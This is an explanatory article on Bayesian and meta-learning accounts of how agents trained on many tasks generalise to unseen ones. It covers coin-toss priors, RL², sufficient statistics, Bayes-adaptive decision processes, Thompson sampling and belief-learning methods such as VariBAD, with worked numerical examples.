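# Bayesian and meta-learning accounts of how agents generalise to unseen tasks

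## What does it mean to generalise across a distribution of tasks?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning that studies how practice on many tasks helps a system learn new ones faster. Ordinary training fits a system to one task, so an agent trained to find rewards in a single maze learns only that maze. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring them. If the agent also has a memory, it can adapt to a new maze within a few steps, with no further change to its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

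The Bayesian account treats this adaptation as inference. A well-trained agent behaves as if it kept a list of the tasks it might be facing, weighted each one by how often it came up in training, and revised those weights as it got more evidence. We can use this description to work out which new tasks the agent should handle well, though the answer depends a good deal on what "new" means.

### Coins, episodes and task distributions

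A *task* is one environment or source of data, and the agent isn't told which one it has been given. In one of the simplest tasks, the agent watches a coin being tossed and predicts the next toss without knowing the coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads. An *episode* is the stretch of experience, say a hundred tosses, during which the task stays the same. When the episode ends, the experimenter clears the agent's memory and replaces the coin with another.

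The experimenter draws each coin from a *task distribution*. In one distribution, the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. In another, all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The *support* of a distribution is the set of tasks that have non-zero probability under it (or non-zero probability density, if the tasks span a continuous range). A fair coin is therefore in the support of the uniform distribution but not of the two-coin distribution.

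Forecasting becomes decision-making once the forecast has consequences. Suppose the agent calls heads or tails before each toss and earns a point for every correct call. The point is a *reward*, the quantity that the agent's training tries to maximise. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for every history the agent might have seen. Because the policy depends on the history, the agent's behaviour can change while its policy stays the same. For example, an agent with the fixed policy "call heads whenever heads have outnumbered tails so far, and otherwise call tails" adapts to whichever coin it meets.

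### Two speeds of learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained agents of this kind on a slightly harder game. On every round, the agent chose between two slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. The agent was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory by feeding its internal activity back into itself at every step. Its inputs were its last action, the last reward and the round number. Each episode lasted 100 rounds and began with a new pair of machines and a cleared memory. After 20,000 episodes, the experimenters froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new episodes.

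The network in this experiment learns at two speeds. Across thousands of episodes, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm makes small changes to the weights to increase the total reward. Within a test episode the weights are fixed, so the network can find the better machine only through changes in the activity of its memory. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from the inputs, performance was at chance. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same arrangement, in which the weights encode a "fast" learning algorithm and the activations store the state of that algorithm on the current task.

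There may be a parallel in animals. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites work by Hattori and colleagues on reversal learning, where the rewarded choice switches from time to time. Learning across sessions relied on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on ongoing activity in the same region.

*Memory-based meta-learning* trains a network with memory across many tasks so that it can then adapt to each new task through its memory, with its weights fixed. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *optimiser-based* for methods such as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which instead prepare a network to adapt to each new task by gradient descent, which changes its weights. Researchers usually speak of *in-context learning* when a sequence model,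 such as a language model, adapts to examples in its input with its weights fixed.

### Where the idea came from

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a small number of algorithms could not capture the essence of learning. In the 1990s, Sebastian Thrun found in an object-recognition domain that learners which carry knowledge from one task to the next generalise more accurately from less data. Thrun and Pratt then edited *Learning to Learn* (1998), which included Jonathan Baxter's chapter *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*. Baxter started from Hume's point that induction has no a priori basis, so any learner needs some bias in order to generalise, and asked how a machine could acquire that bias from experience instead of from its designer. He modelled tasks as draws from a probability distribution. In the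 Bayesian version of his model, that distribution is an "objective" prior, which the learner does not know and estimates from the tasks it meets. He noted that the learner can still only choose among the biases its designer has made available. Other researchers asked whether a network could learn with its weights fixed. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithms of networks whose weights change. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, designed networks whose weights encode a learning algorithm while loops of activity hold what the network has learned.

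*Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) obtained such a learning algorithm by training a network with gradient descent. Earlier attempts had mostly used evolutionary search, which limited them to small networks. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to answer the new input. The underlying function stayed the same for a whole sequence and then changed. Simpler recurrent networks failed even on a set of elementary Boolean functions, but a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a recurrent design that holds information over many steps) succeeded. A larger LSTM with 5,373 weights learned to approximate unfamiliar quadratic functions of two variables after about 35 examples. The paper also includes a very short "Bayes view", which describes meta-learning as continually adjusting the prior of the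 learning algorithm inside the network. Fifteen years later, two groups applied the method to reinforcement learning, where the network receives only its past actions and their rewards, not correct answers. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called their version RL² because one reinforcement-learning algorithm trains another. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning and explicitly referred to the training distribution over tasks as "the prior".

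### Bayes' rule on two coins

What a prior does is easiest to see with the two-coin distribution. The agent knows that its coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8, and before the first toss it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. Bayes' rule says how to revise them:

P(coin | tosses) = P(coin) × P(tosses | coin) / P(tosses)

The denominator is the sum of the products P(coin) × P(tosses | coin) over all the coins, which makes the revised probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the tosses come up heads, heads, tails. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 for the 0.2 coin and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 for the 0.8 coin. The sum is 0.08, so the revised probability is 0.064 / 0.08 = 0.8 for the 0.8 coin and 0.016 / 0.08 = 0.2 for the 0.2 coin. These revised probabilities are called the *posterior*.

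To forecast the next toss, the agent averages what the two coins predict, giving each a weight equal to its posterior probability: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This average is the *posterior predictive*. It moves with every toss:

| Tosses so far | Probability of the 0.8 coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 |

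The last row repeats the second because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so a tail cancels a head. The agent only needs to remember the surplus of heads over tails, not the order or number of tosses. This surplus is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the forecast.

A different task distribution leads to a different forecast from the same tosses. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the posterior predictive probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), a formula that Ortega and colleagues use in their coin example. After heads, heads, tails, it gives 0.60. The surplus of heads over tails is no longer enough to make the forecast, so the agent has to keep both counts.

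Training pushes a memory-based meta-learner towards Bayesian forecasts, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it, because no other forecasts do better on average over the coins used in training. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) makes reaching these forecasts conditional on a sufficiently expressive model and an optimisation procedure that finds the global optimum. When both conditions hold, the training distribution acts as the prior and is called the *task prior*.

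### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers apply the phrase "unseen task" to at least four situations, and the theory promises something different in each.

The mildest kind of unseen task is a new draw from the training distribution. Suppose that training drew biases uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the test coin has a bias of 0.437, which never came up in training. The guarantee is strongest in this case, because an agent that has reached the Bayesian solution achieves the best average result possible without knowing the coin's bias. It applies only to the average over draws, so someone who always forecast 0.437 would do better on this coin, though badly on most others. It also doesn't cover how many tasks training must contain before the network reaches that solution. If the distribution contained only two coins, every test coin would be familiar from training, and only the sequence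 of tosses could be new.

A task may also lie in the support but be more common at test than in training. Suppose 99 in every 100 training coins have bias 0.2 and the other has bias 0.8, and the test uses only the 0.8 coin. The agent begins with odds of 99 to 1 against the right coin. Each surplus head multiplies the odds in its favour by four, so the agent needs four more heads than tails before it favours that coin, which takes about seven tosses on average. Ortega and colleagues show more generally that a Bayesian forecaster's predictions converge on those of the true source, and that the extra loss per step, averaged over the episode, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, with a larger constant for rarer tasks. The agent therefore still learns the coin, but it does worse than an agent trained on the test distribution would have, because it began by treating the coin as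 unlikely.

An *out-of-distribution task* lies outside the support of the task distribution. The agent's forecasts are no longer guaranteed to converge on such a task, because the proof assumes that the true source is among the agent's hypotheses. Ortega and colleagues list out-of-distribution generalisation among the problems still to be solved. An agent with the two-coin prior that meets a coin of bias 0.95 will never forecast heads with a probability above 0.8, however many flips it sees. The agent does worse on a source that strictly alternates, starting with heads. After every head it forecasts another head with probability 0.68, but a tail follows and the forecast returns to 0.50. This cycle repeats for the whole episode. A person would easily spot the pattern, but the agent cannot learn it because all its hypotheses are coins.

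In published experiments, it is easy to miss the difference between a shift in task frequency and a departure from the support. Wang and colleagues evaluate their agents on the training distribution or on "slight modifications" of it. In one modification, they train an agent on pairs of machines with payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and test it on pairs with 0.1 and 0.9. Strictly speaking, the test tasks are out of distribution, even though they resemble the training tasks and the better machine is if anything easier to find.

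Finally, the task may be familiar but the episode longer than any in training. Bayes' rule treats the hundred-and-first toss like the hundredth. A trained network may not, because a longer episode can drive its memory into states that no training episode reached, where training never rewarded the right response. Ortega and colleagues note that the network's behaviour then depends on how well it extrapolates. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on episodes of 20 steps and ran them for 30 in a few illustrative cases, one forecasting task and one with two slot machines, and the behaviour stayed almost identical to that of the Bayesian solution. This is encouraging, but ten extra steps is a modest extension and is little evidence of how networks behave in episodes many times the training length.

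## Why does training across many tasks teach a network to update like a Bayesian?

A network moves towards Bayesian forecasts because of the way training scores them. Ortega and colleagues work this out for sequential prediction, in which a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The scoring rule is the *log loss*, −log q, where q is the probability the network had assigned to the symbol that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. For a coin toss, a forecast of 0.5 for heads gives a loss of 1 bit however the coin lands. A forecast of 0.8 for heads gives a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads but 2.32 bits if it lands tails, so the more confident forecast has a lower average loss only if it is right fairly often.

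### The training procedure

For the coin game, the training algorithm of Ortega and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw a coin from the task distribution, without telling the network which coin it is.
2. Put the network's memory into a fixed starting state, the same for every episode.
3. Give the network the previous toss (or a dummy symbol at the start). The network combines it with the memory and returns a forecast and a new memory state.
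4. Toss the coin and add the log loss of the forecast to a running total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the episode ends.
6. After a batch of episodes, change the weights slightly to reduce the total loss, then start again with new coins.

When the loss stops falling, the experimenter freezes the weights.

The loss in step 4 depends on the forecast and the toss, but not on which coin was tossed. If the network received the coin's bias as an extra input, its best forecast would repeat that bias, and it would have nothing to infer. Because the bias is hidden, the earlier tosses are the only useful evidence. The fixed starting state in step 2 ensures that the memory holds no information about the new coin before the first toss.

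### Why the training data already follow Bayes' rule

Suppose that training uses the two-coin distribution and runs for 10,000 episodes, about 5,000 with each coin. About 1,000 of the episodes using the coin with bias 0.2 begin with heads, compared with about 4,000 of those using the coin with bias 0.8. The 0.8 coin therefore produces about 80 per cent of the episodes that begin with heads, which matches the posterior probability that Bayes' rule assigns to that coin after one head. This proportion arises without any explicit calculation of the posterior, because the 0.2 coin produces fewer sequences that begin with heads.

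The same count also gives the forecast for the second toss, which is heads in about 200 of the 1,000 episodes with the 0.2 coin and about 3,200 of the 4,000 with the 0.8 coin. That makes about 3,400 out of 5,000, or 0.68, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as filtered by Bayes' rule. To an observer who knows only the history so far, the next symbol looks like a draw from the posterior predictive.

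The network therefore only has to match frequencies. Let q be its forecast for heads after a first head. Over the 5,000 episodes, the total loss from this forecast is −3,400 log q − 1,600 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.68, where it averages 0.904 bits per toss. A network that settled on the more likely coin and forecast 0.8 would average 0.962 bits, because it would be overconfident in the 1,000 episodes with the other coin. Fitting a curve to data thus produces the averaging over hypotheses that defines a Bayesian forecast. This is *amortised inference*, in which training does the work of inference in advance and the fixed network then returns the answer directly.

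### The general result

The argument for any set of tasks needs a little notation. Write θ for a task, P(θ) for its prior probability, x for a whole sequence of observations, and P(x | θ) for the probability that the task produces that sequence. The network's successive forecasts multiply to give a probability π(x) for the whole sequence, so its losses over the episode add up to −log π(x). The average over tasks and sequences is

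expected loss = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) × [−log π(x)]

The network does not know θ, so π(x) is the same whichever task produced x. Summing over the tasks first gives

expected loss = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

P(x) is the *mixture over tasks*, the overall probability of seeing x when the task is unknown. The expected loss now has the form of a *cross-entropy*, the average log loss of someone who forecasts with π when the data follow P. To find the best π, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, subtract the loss that the mixture itself would incur:

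expected loss of π − expected loss of P = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)]

The right-hand side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far π is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals P. This is Gibbs' inequality. It follows from substituting z = π(x) / P(x) into ln z ≤ z − 1, where equality holds only at z = 1, and averaging over P. The mixture therefore uniquely minimises the expected loss.

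The mixture may look like a fixed average of the tasks, but its forecasts adapt. Dividing the probability of the past and the next symbol together by the probability of the past alone gives

P(next | past) = P(past, next) / P(past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

The last expression is the posterior predictive. In the two-coin game, the mixture's probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, and its probability of a first head is 0.5, so the ratio is again 0.68.

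*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with a Bayesian predictor that is given the family of sources and the prior but not the source of the current sequence. The paper applies the same identity at each step, so a network's expected loss is the Bayesian predictor's loss plus the average divergence between the two forecasts. In the example above, forecasting 0.8 instead of 0.68 raises the expected loss from 0.904 to 0.962 bits. An experimenter who can compute the Bayesian forecasts can therefore use a network's loss to measure its distance from them, without knowing which task produced each sequence.

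The divergence in the identity is an average over histories, weighted by how often they occur, so a network can have a very small average gap and still forecast badly after a history that is rare in training. Training does not constrain the forecast at all after a history with zero probability. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not show that the network computes a posterior. The theorem determines the best predictor's outputs, but not how it calculates them.

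The task distribution supplies the prior, and the loss determines which summary of the posterior a network learns to output. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, train networks on simulated datasets to estimate the parameters behind them or to choose between statistical models. The loss compares the network's output with the correct answer, which the network never receives as an input. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of a parameter estimate, and the posterior probabilities of the models minimise the expected log loss on the model's identity. In the two-coin game, a network trained to identify the coin should assign a probability of 0.80 to the 0.8 coin after one head, while a network trained to estimate the bias should return 0.68.

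### What the memory must hold

A hundred tosses can come out in 2^100 different orders, far too many for a network to learn a separate forecast for each. The best forecast doesn't usually depend on every detail of the history, though. Suppose that every bias b between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The mixture probability of a particular sequence with h heads and t tails is then the average of b^h (1 − b)^t over all biases, which works out as h! t! / (h + t + 1)!. Adding one more head to the sequence and dividing by the original probability leaves

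P(heads | past) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

This is the formula given earlier for the uniform prior. It does not depend on the order of the tosses, so the two counts are enough.

Ortega and colleagues picture the predictor as a machine whose states are pairs of head and tail counts. It starts at (0, 0), and each toss adds one to the matching count. Heads-tails and tails-heads both lead to (1, 1), so the machine treats the two histories identically from then on. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible states. A network that merges equivalent histories has to learn what follows each state only once.

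| Tosses so far | State (heads, tails) | Forecast for heads, uniform prior | Forecast for heads, two-coin prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| heads, tails or tails, heads | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads, heads | (2, 0) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, tails | (2, 1) | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The two priors give almost the same forecasts until the last row. Under the uniform prior, a tail after two heads makes intermediate biases more plausible, and the forecast drops to 0.60. The two-coin prior contains no coins with intermediate biases, so the forecast only returns to 0.68. A network trained on the two-coin distribution could use a simpler machine whose states record only the surplus of heads over tails.

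Training does not require a network to use the fewest possible memory states. A network could store heads-tails and tails-heads as different states, as long as it made the same forecasts from both. Ortega and colleagues point out that trained networks often do keep more states than they need, and that two training runs with different initial weights can produce different machines. Still, when they trained an LSTM on ten-toss episodes and plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the pattern closely resembled the grid of counts.

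Other tasks require much more memory. If no two histories are equivalent, the number of cases the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Li and Yang note that most statistical models outside the exponential families (which include coin tosses and normal distributions) have no sufficient statistic of fixed size. A network that compresses all its observations into one fixed-length summary may therefore lose information it needs. Li and Yang's network makes a first estimate from averages over the data, then corrects it by processing the observations again together with that estimate.

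A transformer can also look back at earlier inputs through its attention mechanism. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention could select and add up the relevant observations, and the feed-forward layers could then convert the totals into a forecast. For coins, the totals would be the counts of heads and tails under any prior, and only the conversion would differ. After two heads and one tail, the forecast probability of heads would be 0.60 under the uniform prior and 0.68 under the two-coin prior. Feder and Urbanke propose this design for others to test in trained networks. But the transformer's size and the length of input it can handle limit how well it can approximate the growing state.

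### Why a network without memory falls short

Genewein and colleagues prove that a model needs some memory to predict like a Bayesian. They call a model *memoryless* if its forecast at each step may depend on the step number but not on earlier observations. Their theorem covers any set of tasks in which at least two persistently give some next symbol different probabilities. Coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 qualify, because the probabilities differ by 0.6 at every toss. For such a set, no memoryless model's forecasts can approach those of the Bayesian mixture on every task.

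A memoryless model ignores the tosses, so at each step it makes the same forecast for both coins. As evidence accumulates, the Bayesian forecast for heads converges to 0.2 with the 0.2 coin and to 0.8 with the 0.8 coin. One sequence of forecasts cannot converge to both values, so a memoryless model cannot approach the Bayesian forecasts on both coins.

This argument holds however large or flexible the model is. A memoryless network that could represent any coin perfectly when trained on that coin alone would still fail on the mixture, because it can't tell which coin it faces. Genewein and colleagues say that the argument extends to models that see only a fixed number of recent observations, although they expect longer windows to give better approximations. For example, suppose an agent sees only the last three tosses of a coin from the two-coin distribution. Whenever all three are heads,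 its best forecast for another head is 0.79. An agent with full memory that has already watched the 0.2 coin for several hundred tosses will keep its forecast close to 0.2 after the same three heads. Three heads in a row will keep occurring occasionally, so the agent with the three-toss window will keep overestimating the chance of another head from this coin.

### Realisability and convergence

The derivation identifies the best predictor but does not prove that a given network will become it. Genewein and colleagues state two conditions for this to happen. *Realisability* means that some setting of the network's weights represents the Bayesian solution. A memoryless network fails this condition, as can a recurrent network whose memory is too small for the sufficient statistic. *Convergence* means that training reaches such a setting. Even a large enough network can fail this condition,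 because gradient descent makes small local changes and may settle on suboptimal weights.

The derivation also concerns the expected loss over the whole task distribution, whereas training averages the loss over only the sampled episodes. This average gets closer to the expectation as training goes on if every batch uses newly drawn tasks, but it may not if the tasks come from a fixed, limited pool.

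Ortega and colleagues concede that it is "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser. Whether it does depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the memory capacity and the complexity of the strategy that the tasks require. Genewein and colleagues likewise treat it as an open question whether ordinary networks meet the two conditions, and they test this experimentally. When a network's loss stays above the Bayesian loss, the size of the gap doesn't show which condition has failed, because either a larger network or more training of the same network might close it.

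### Bounds for particular architectures

Recent proofs replace the bare assumption of realisability with estimates of how large a network must be and how much training data it needs. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression tasks. Each task is an unknown function. The network sees some inputs with noisy outputs, then predicts the value of the function at a new input. Under squared loss the best prediction is the posterior mean, and the expected error of any network splits exactly into two parts:

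expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the Bayesian ones. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty about the function that remains once the examples are known, which even a perfect network cannot remove. More training can therefore reduce only the Bayes gap, while more examples at test time reduce the posterior variance.

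For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m / (pN) + 1/N

if one ignores logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training sequences, each with its own randomly drawn function, and p is the number of examples in each sequence. The network computes m features from every example, and d is the number of coordinates in an example, counting the input and the output together. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the Bayesian prediction responds more smoothly to small changes in the examples.

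A network with more features can approximate the Bayesian solution more closely, which reduces m^(−2α/d), but it also has more to learn from the same data, which increases m / (pN). With the best choice of m, the sum of these two terms shrinks in proportion to (pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)). If α is 1 and each input is a single number, then d is 2, and halving this sum takes four times as much data. With ten-dimensional inputs, d is 11, and it takes about 90 times as much. The final term, 1/N, does not depend on p, so in this bound longer training sequences cannot make up for a shortage of tasks.

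The transformer in the theorem has a simplified attention mechanism that gives every example equal weight, whereas ordinary transformers learn how to weight them. Equal weights are reasonable when the order of the examples carries no information, as in this setting, but the bound doesn't automatically apply to other transformers. Wakayama and Suzuki mention a concurrent analysis by Ma and colleagues (2025) that covers softmax attention, the standard kind. In Wakayama and Suzuki's own experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer, the Bayes gap generally shrank as either N or p increased. They regard this as support for the overall shape of the bound but not for its exact exponents.

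A generic network that takes a whole dataset as one long input may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of observations, n. Li and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". Their network avoids it by applying the same small networks to every observation and averaging the results. They prove that such a network can approximate the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The number of weights depends on the accuracy required and the dimensions of an observation and of the parameter, but not directly on n. In well-behaved models, the maximum likelihood estimate becomes almost indistinguishable from the posterior mean, the Bayesian target of training, as n grows. For models with a fixed number of parameters, Li and Yang conclude that the network size and the number of training tasks need only grow polynomially with n.

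Both papers largely assume that optimisation succeeds. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that the trained weights minimise the loss on the training data. Li and Yang allow training to miss that minimum and include the shortfall as a separate error term in their analysis. These results strengthen the case for realisability and show how much training data is enough, but not that gradient descent will find the right weights.

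### Meta-learning from a single stream

So far an experimenter has chosen the tasks, divided the data into episodes and reset the memory. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can also arise unintended, when a network learns to predict one endless stream of data from one source. If the network's memory has a finite number of possible states, at least one of them must recur infinitely often. Cutting the stream at every return to that state produces pieces that each begin with the memory in the same condition, as if after a reset. The hidden state of the source, which determines what the network will observe, may still differ from one piece to the next. The pieces then serve as episodes, and the hidden states serve as tasks. Updating the weights on a sufficiently long window of the stream is in effect training on a batch of episodes from different tasks.

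The argument assumes that the source also has finitely many states and that both the source and the memory change deterministically, with pseudo-random transitions in place of chance. Ortega and colleagues say that the finite-state assumption about the source can be relaxed. The memory must be finite, because a network that recorded its entire past would never return to an earlier state. Even a finite memory may take a very long time to return to one. A memory made of 100 on-off units has about 10^30 possible states, so a return isn't guaranteed within a stream of realistic length, although it may well happen. The source might also be in the same hidden state at every return, which would leave only one task and nothing to infer.

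Where the argument applies, nobody has chosen the task distribution, so nobody has chosen the prior. Ortega and colleagues warn that it is hard to control what a network will meta-learn, and they connect this problem to undesirable emergent behaviour, an open question in AI safety. The Bayesian description may also become less exact when a language model's training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. Feder and Urbanke note that the model then has no well-defined Bayesian predictor to imitate, and they expect the correspondence to fail.

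## How does the account extend from predicting to acting?

In the coin game, the agent's predictions don't affect the tosses, and it sees every one. An agent with two slot machines sees only the payout of the machine it plays, so its actions determine what evidence it gets. To maximise reward, it has to weigh the reward it gives up to get evidence against the extra reward that better-informed choices bring later.

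### A game with two arms

Suppose an agent plays one of two arms at every step. Arm A gives 0.6 points per step on average in every task. Arm B gives 1 point every time in 40 per cent of tasks and nothing in the other 60 per cent. The agent doesn't know which kind of B it faces, but it can find out by playing B once.

The first play of B earns 0.4 points on average, 0.2 fewer than A. Trying B first can still earn more overall if enough steps follow. Over three steps, it earns 3 points if B is good. If B is bad, the agent gets nothing on the first step and then 0.6 from A on each of the other two. The average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.92, compared with 1.80 for playing A throughout. Over two steps, the same plan earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16 on average, compared with 1.20 for A, because the one remaining step is too few to make up the 0.2 points lost on the first. In general, the plan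 earns 0.76n − 0.36 over n steps and A earns 0.6n, so trying B first is better when there are at least three steps. If good Bs were rarer, it would take more steps.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The standard model of sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An agent that doesn't know its task doesn't know some of these probabilities or rewards. The *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, which Michael Duff studied in his 2002 doctoral thesis, makes the agent's uncertainty part of the state. As You and Kurniawati (2025) explain in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, the new state is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the *belief*, the posterior probability of each task given everything observed so far. The pair is all the agent needs to predict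 what comes next, so the enlarged problem is again an ordinary MDP, with no hidden task.

We can therefore solve it by working backwards from the end. Let V_n(s, b) be the highest expected total reward with n steps left, and let V_0 be zero. The *Bellman equation* is

V_n(s, b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{s′, r} P(s′, r | s, a, θ) × [r + V_{n−1}(s′, b′)]

For each action a, the right-hand side averages over the tasks θ the agent might be in, and over the next states s′ and rewards r each task might produce. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′, with b′(θ) proportional to b(θ) × P(s′, r | s, a, θ).

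The two-arm game has only one ordinary state, so only the belief matters. With two steps left and B untried, the best plan is to play A twice, which is worth 1.20. With three steps left, playing A is worth 0.6 + 1.20 = 1.80, because A reveals nothing about B and the belief stays at 0.4. Playing B is worth 0.4 × (1 + 2) + 0.6 × (0 + 1.2) = 1.92. The equation accounts for the value of information through V_{n−1}, which is higher on average when the agent knows which arm is better, and contains no separate bonus for curiosity.

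A policy that satisfies this equation is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected *return* (total reward over an episode) when tasks come from the prior. Computing such a policy directly is rarely practical because the number of beliefs an agent could reach grows very quickly with the length of the episode. You and Kurniawati note that classical methods, which search for the policy with a planner, scale poorly and require advance knowledge of the form of the transitions and rewards.

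### Maximising return over sampled tasks

RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, never solves the Bellman equation. It only adjusts a recurrent network's weights to increase the total reward over sampled tasks. The quantity it maximises, for a policy π and episodes of T steps, is

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) × E[r_1 + … + r_T | θ, π]

The network's input includes the history but not θ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task after a given history is proportional to the product of its prior probability, the probability of the observations in that task, and the probability of the network's actions. The last factor is the same for every task, because θ is not an input to the network, so it cancels and leaves the belief b. After any history, the average reward and the distribution of the next observation in the training data match those in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. J(π) is therefore the expected return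 of π in that MDP, starting from the task prior, and the policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal.

As with prediction, this identifies the target of training but doesn't prove that a network reaches it. The policy can be easy to represent. In the two-arm game, the network's memory needs to record only whether B is untried, good or bad, and how many steps remain. Finding the right weights is harder than in prediction, because an acting network's training data come from its own imperfect policy, whereas a predictor's forecasts don't affect the data it learns from. Ortega and colleagues point out that generating data from the right distribution would require the optimal policy, which isn't known in advance, so training has to improve the policy as it goes.

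The two-arm game shows how training can go wrong. A network that tries B first but then plays A regardless of the result earns 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6 over three steps, less than the 1.8 it would earn by ignoring B. Exploration raises the return only if the network uses what it finds. If training suppresses B before the network has learned to respond to B's payout, the network can settle on A permanently. Ortega and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a nearly random policy and gradually letting it favour the actions with the highest estimated value. This gives the network time to learn what follows from actions that look bad at first.

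### Thompson sampling

A simpler way to act under uncertainty is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one task at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best in that task. In the two-arm game, B is the best arm with probability 0.4, so the agent plays B with probability 0.4 at each step until it first tries B, regardless of how many steps remain.

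| Steps in the episode | Always A | B first, then the better arm | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.24 | 7.24 | 7.00 |

Thompson sampling explores too much in short episodes, since it sometimes tries B when too little time remains to benefit. In longer episodes it explores too late. An agent that knew the task would earn 0.76 points per step on average, and the *regret* of a policy is the reward it misses relative to such an agent. Over a long episode, the Bayes-optimal policy has a total regret of 0.36 points and Thompson sampling has about 0.60. This 0.24-point difference does not grow with episode length, so it soon becomes negligible per step.

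The gap can be much larger in other games. Suppose one of 100 boxes gives a point every time the agent opens it, the others give nothing, and the agent can use a step to read a label that names the right box. A Bayes-optimal agent with enough time reads the label first. Thompson sampling never does, because reading the label isn't the best action in any single task, so it needs about 50 tries on average to find the box. Ortega and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of the loss. A Thompson sampler minimises log loss when predicting what an expert who knows the task would do, but it does not achieve the highest return.

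### Learning an explicit belief

An RL² network has to learn what to remember. VariBAD, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, instead gives the policy an explicit belief about the task. You and Kurniawati class it as a *task-inference* method, meaning one that describes each task by a small set of unknown numbers. One network takes the history as input and outputs the belief, which is an approximate posterior over these numbers. Another network uses the numbers to predict states and rewards. The policy receives the current state and the belief, and is trained to maximise its return. The target is again the Bayes-optimal policy, provided the learned belief keeps everything relevant to future decisions.

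The belief in VariBAD is approximate because fitting the model exactly would require averaging the probability of the data over every possible value of the task numbers, and with neural networks that average has no formula. VariBAD and similar methods instead assume a Gaussian posterior and maximise a lower bound on the average. You and Kurniawati point out that this can leave a gap between the approximate posterior and the true one, and can lead to *posterior collapse*, where the belief carries almost no information about the task.

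GLiBRL, the method You and Kurniawati propose, restricts the model so that Bayes' rule has an exact solution. A neural network turns each state and action into a set of features, and the predicted next state and reward are linear in the unknown numbers that describe the task, with Gaussian noise of unknown size. With a suitable prior, a fixed formula updates the posterior after each observation, and the order of the observations makes no difference. On simulated locomotion and robot-manipulation tasks, You and Kurniawati report that GLiBRL had the highest overall performance of the methods they compared, which included RL² and VariBAD.

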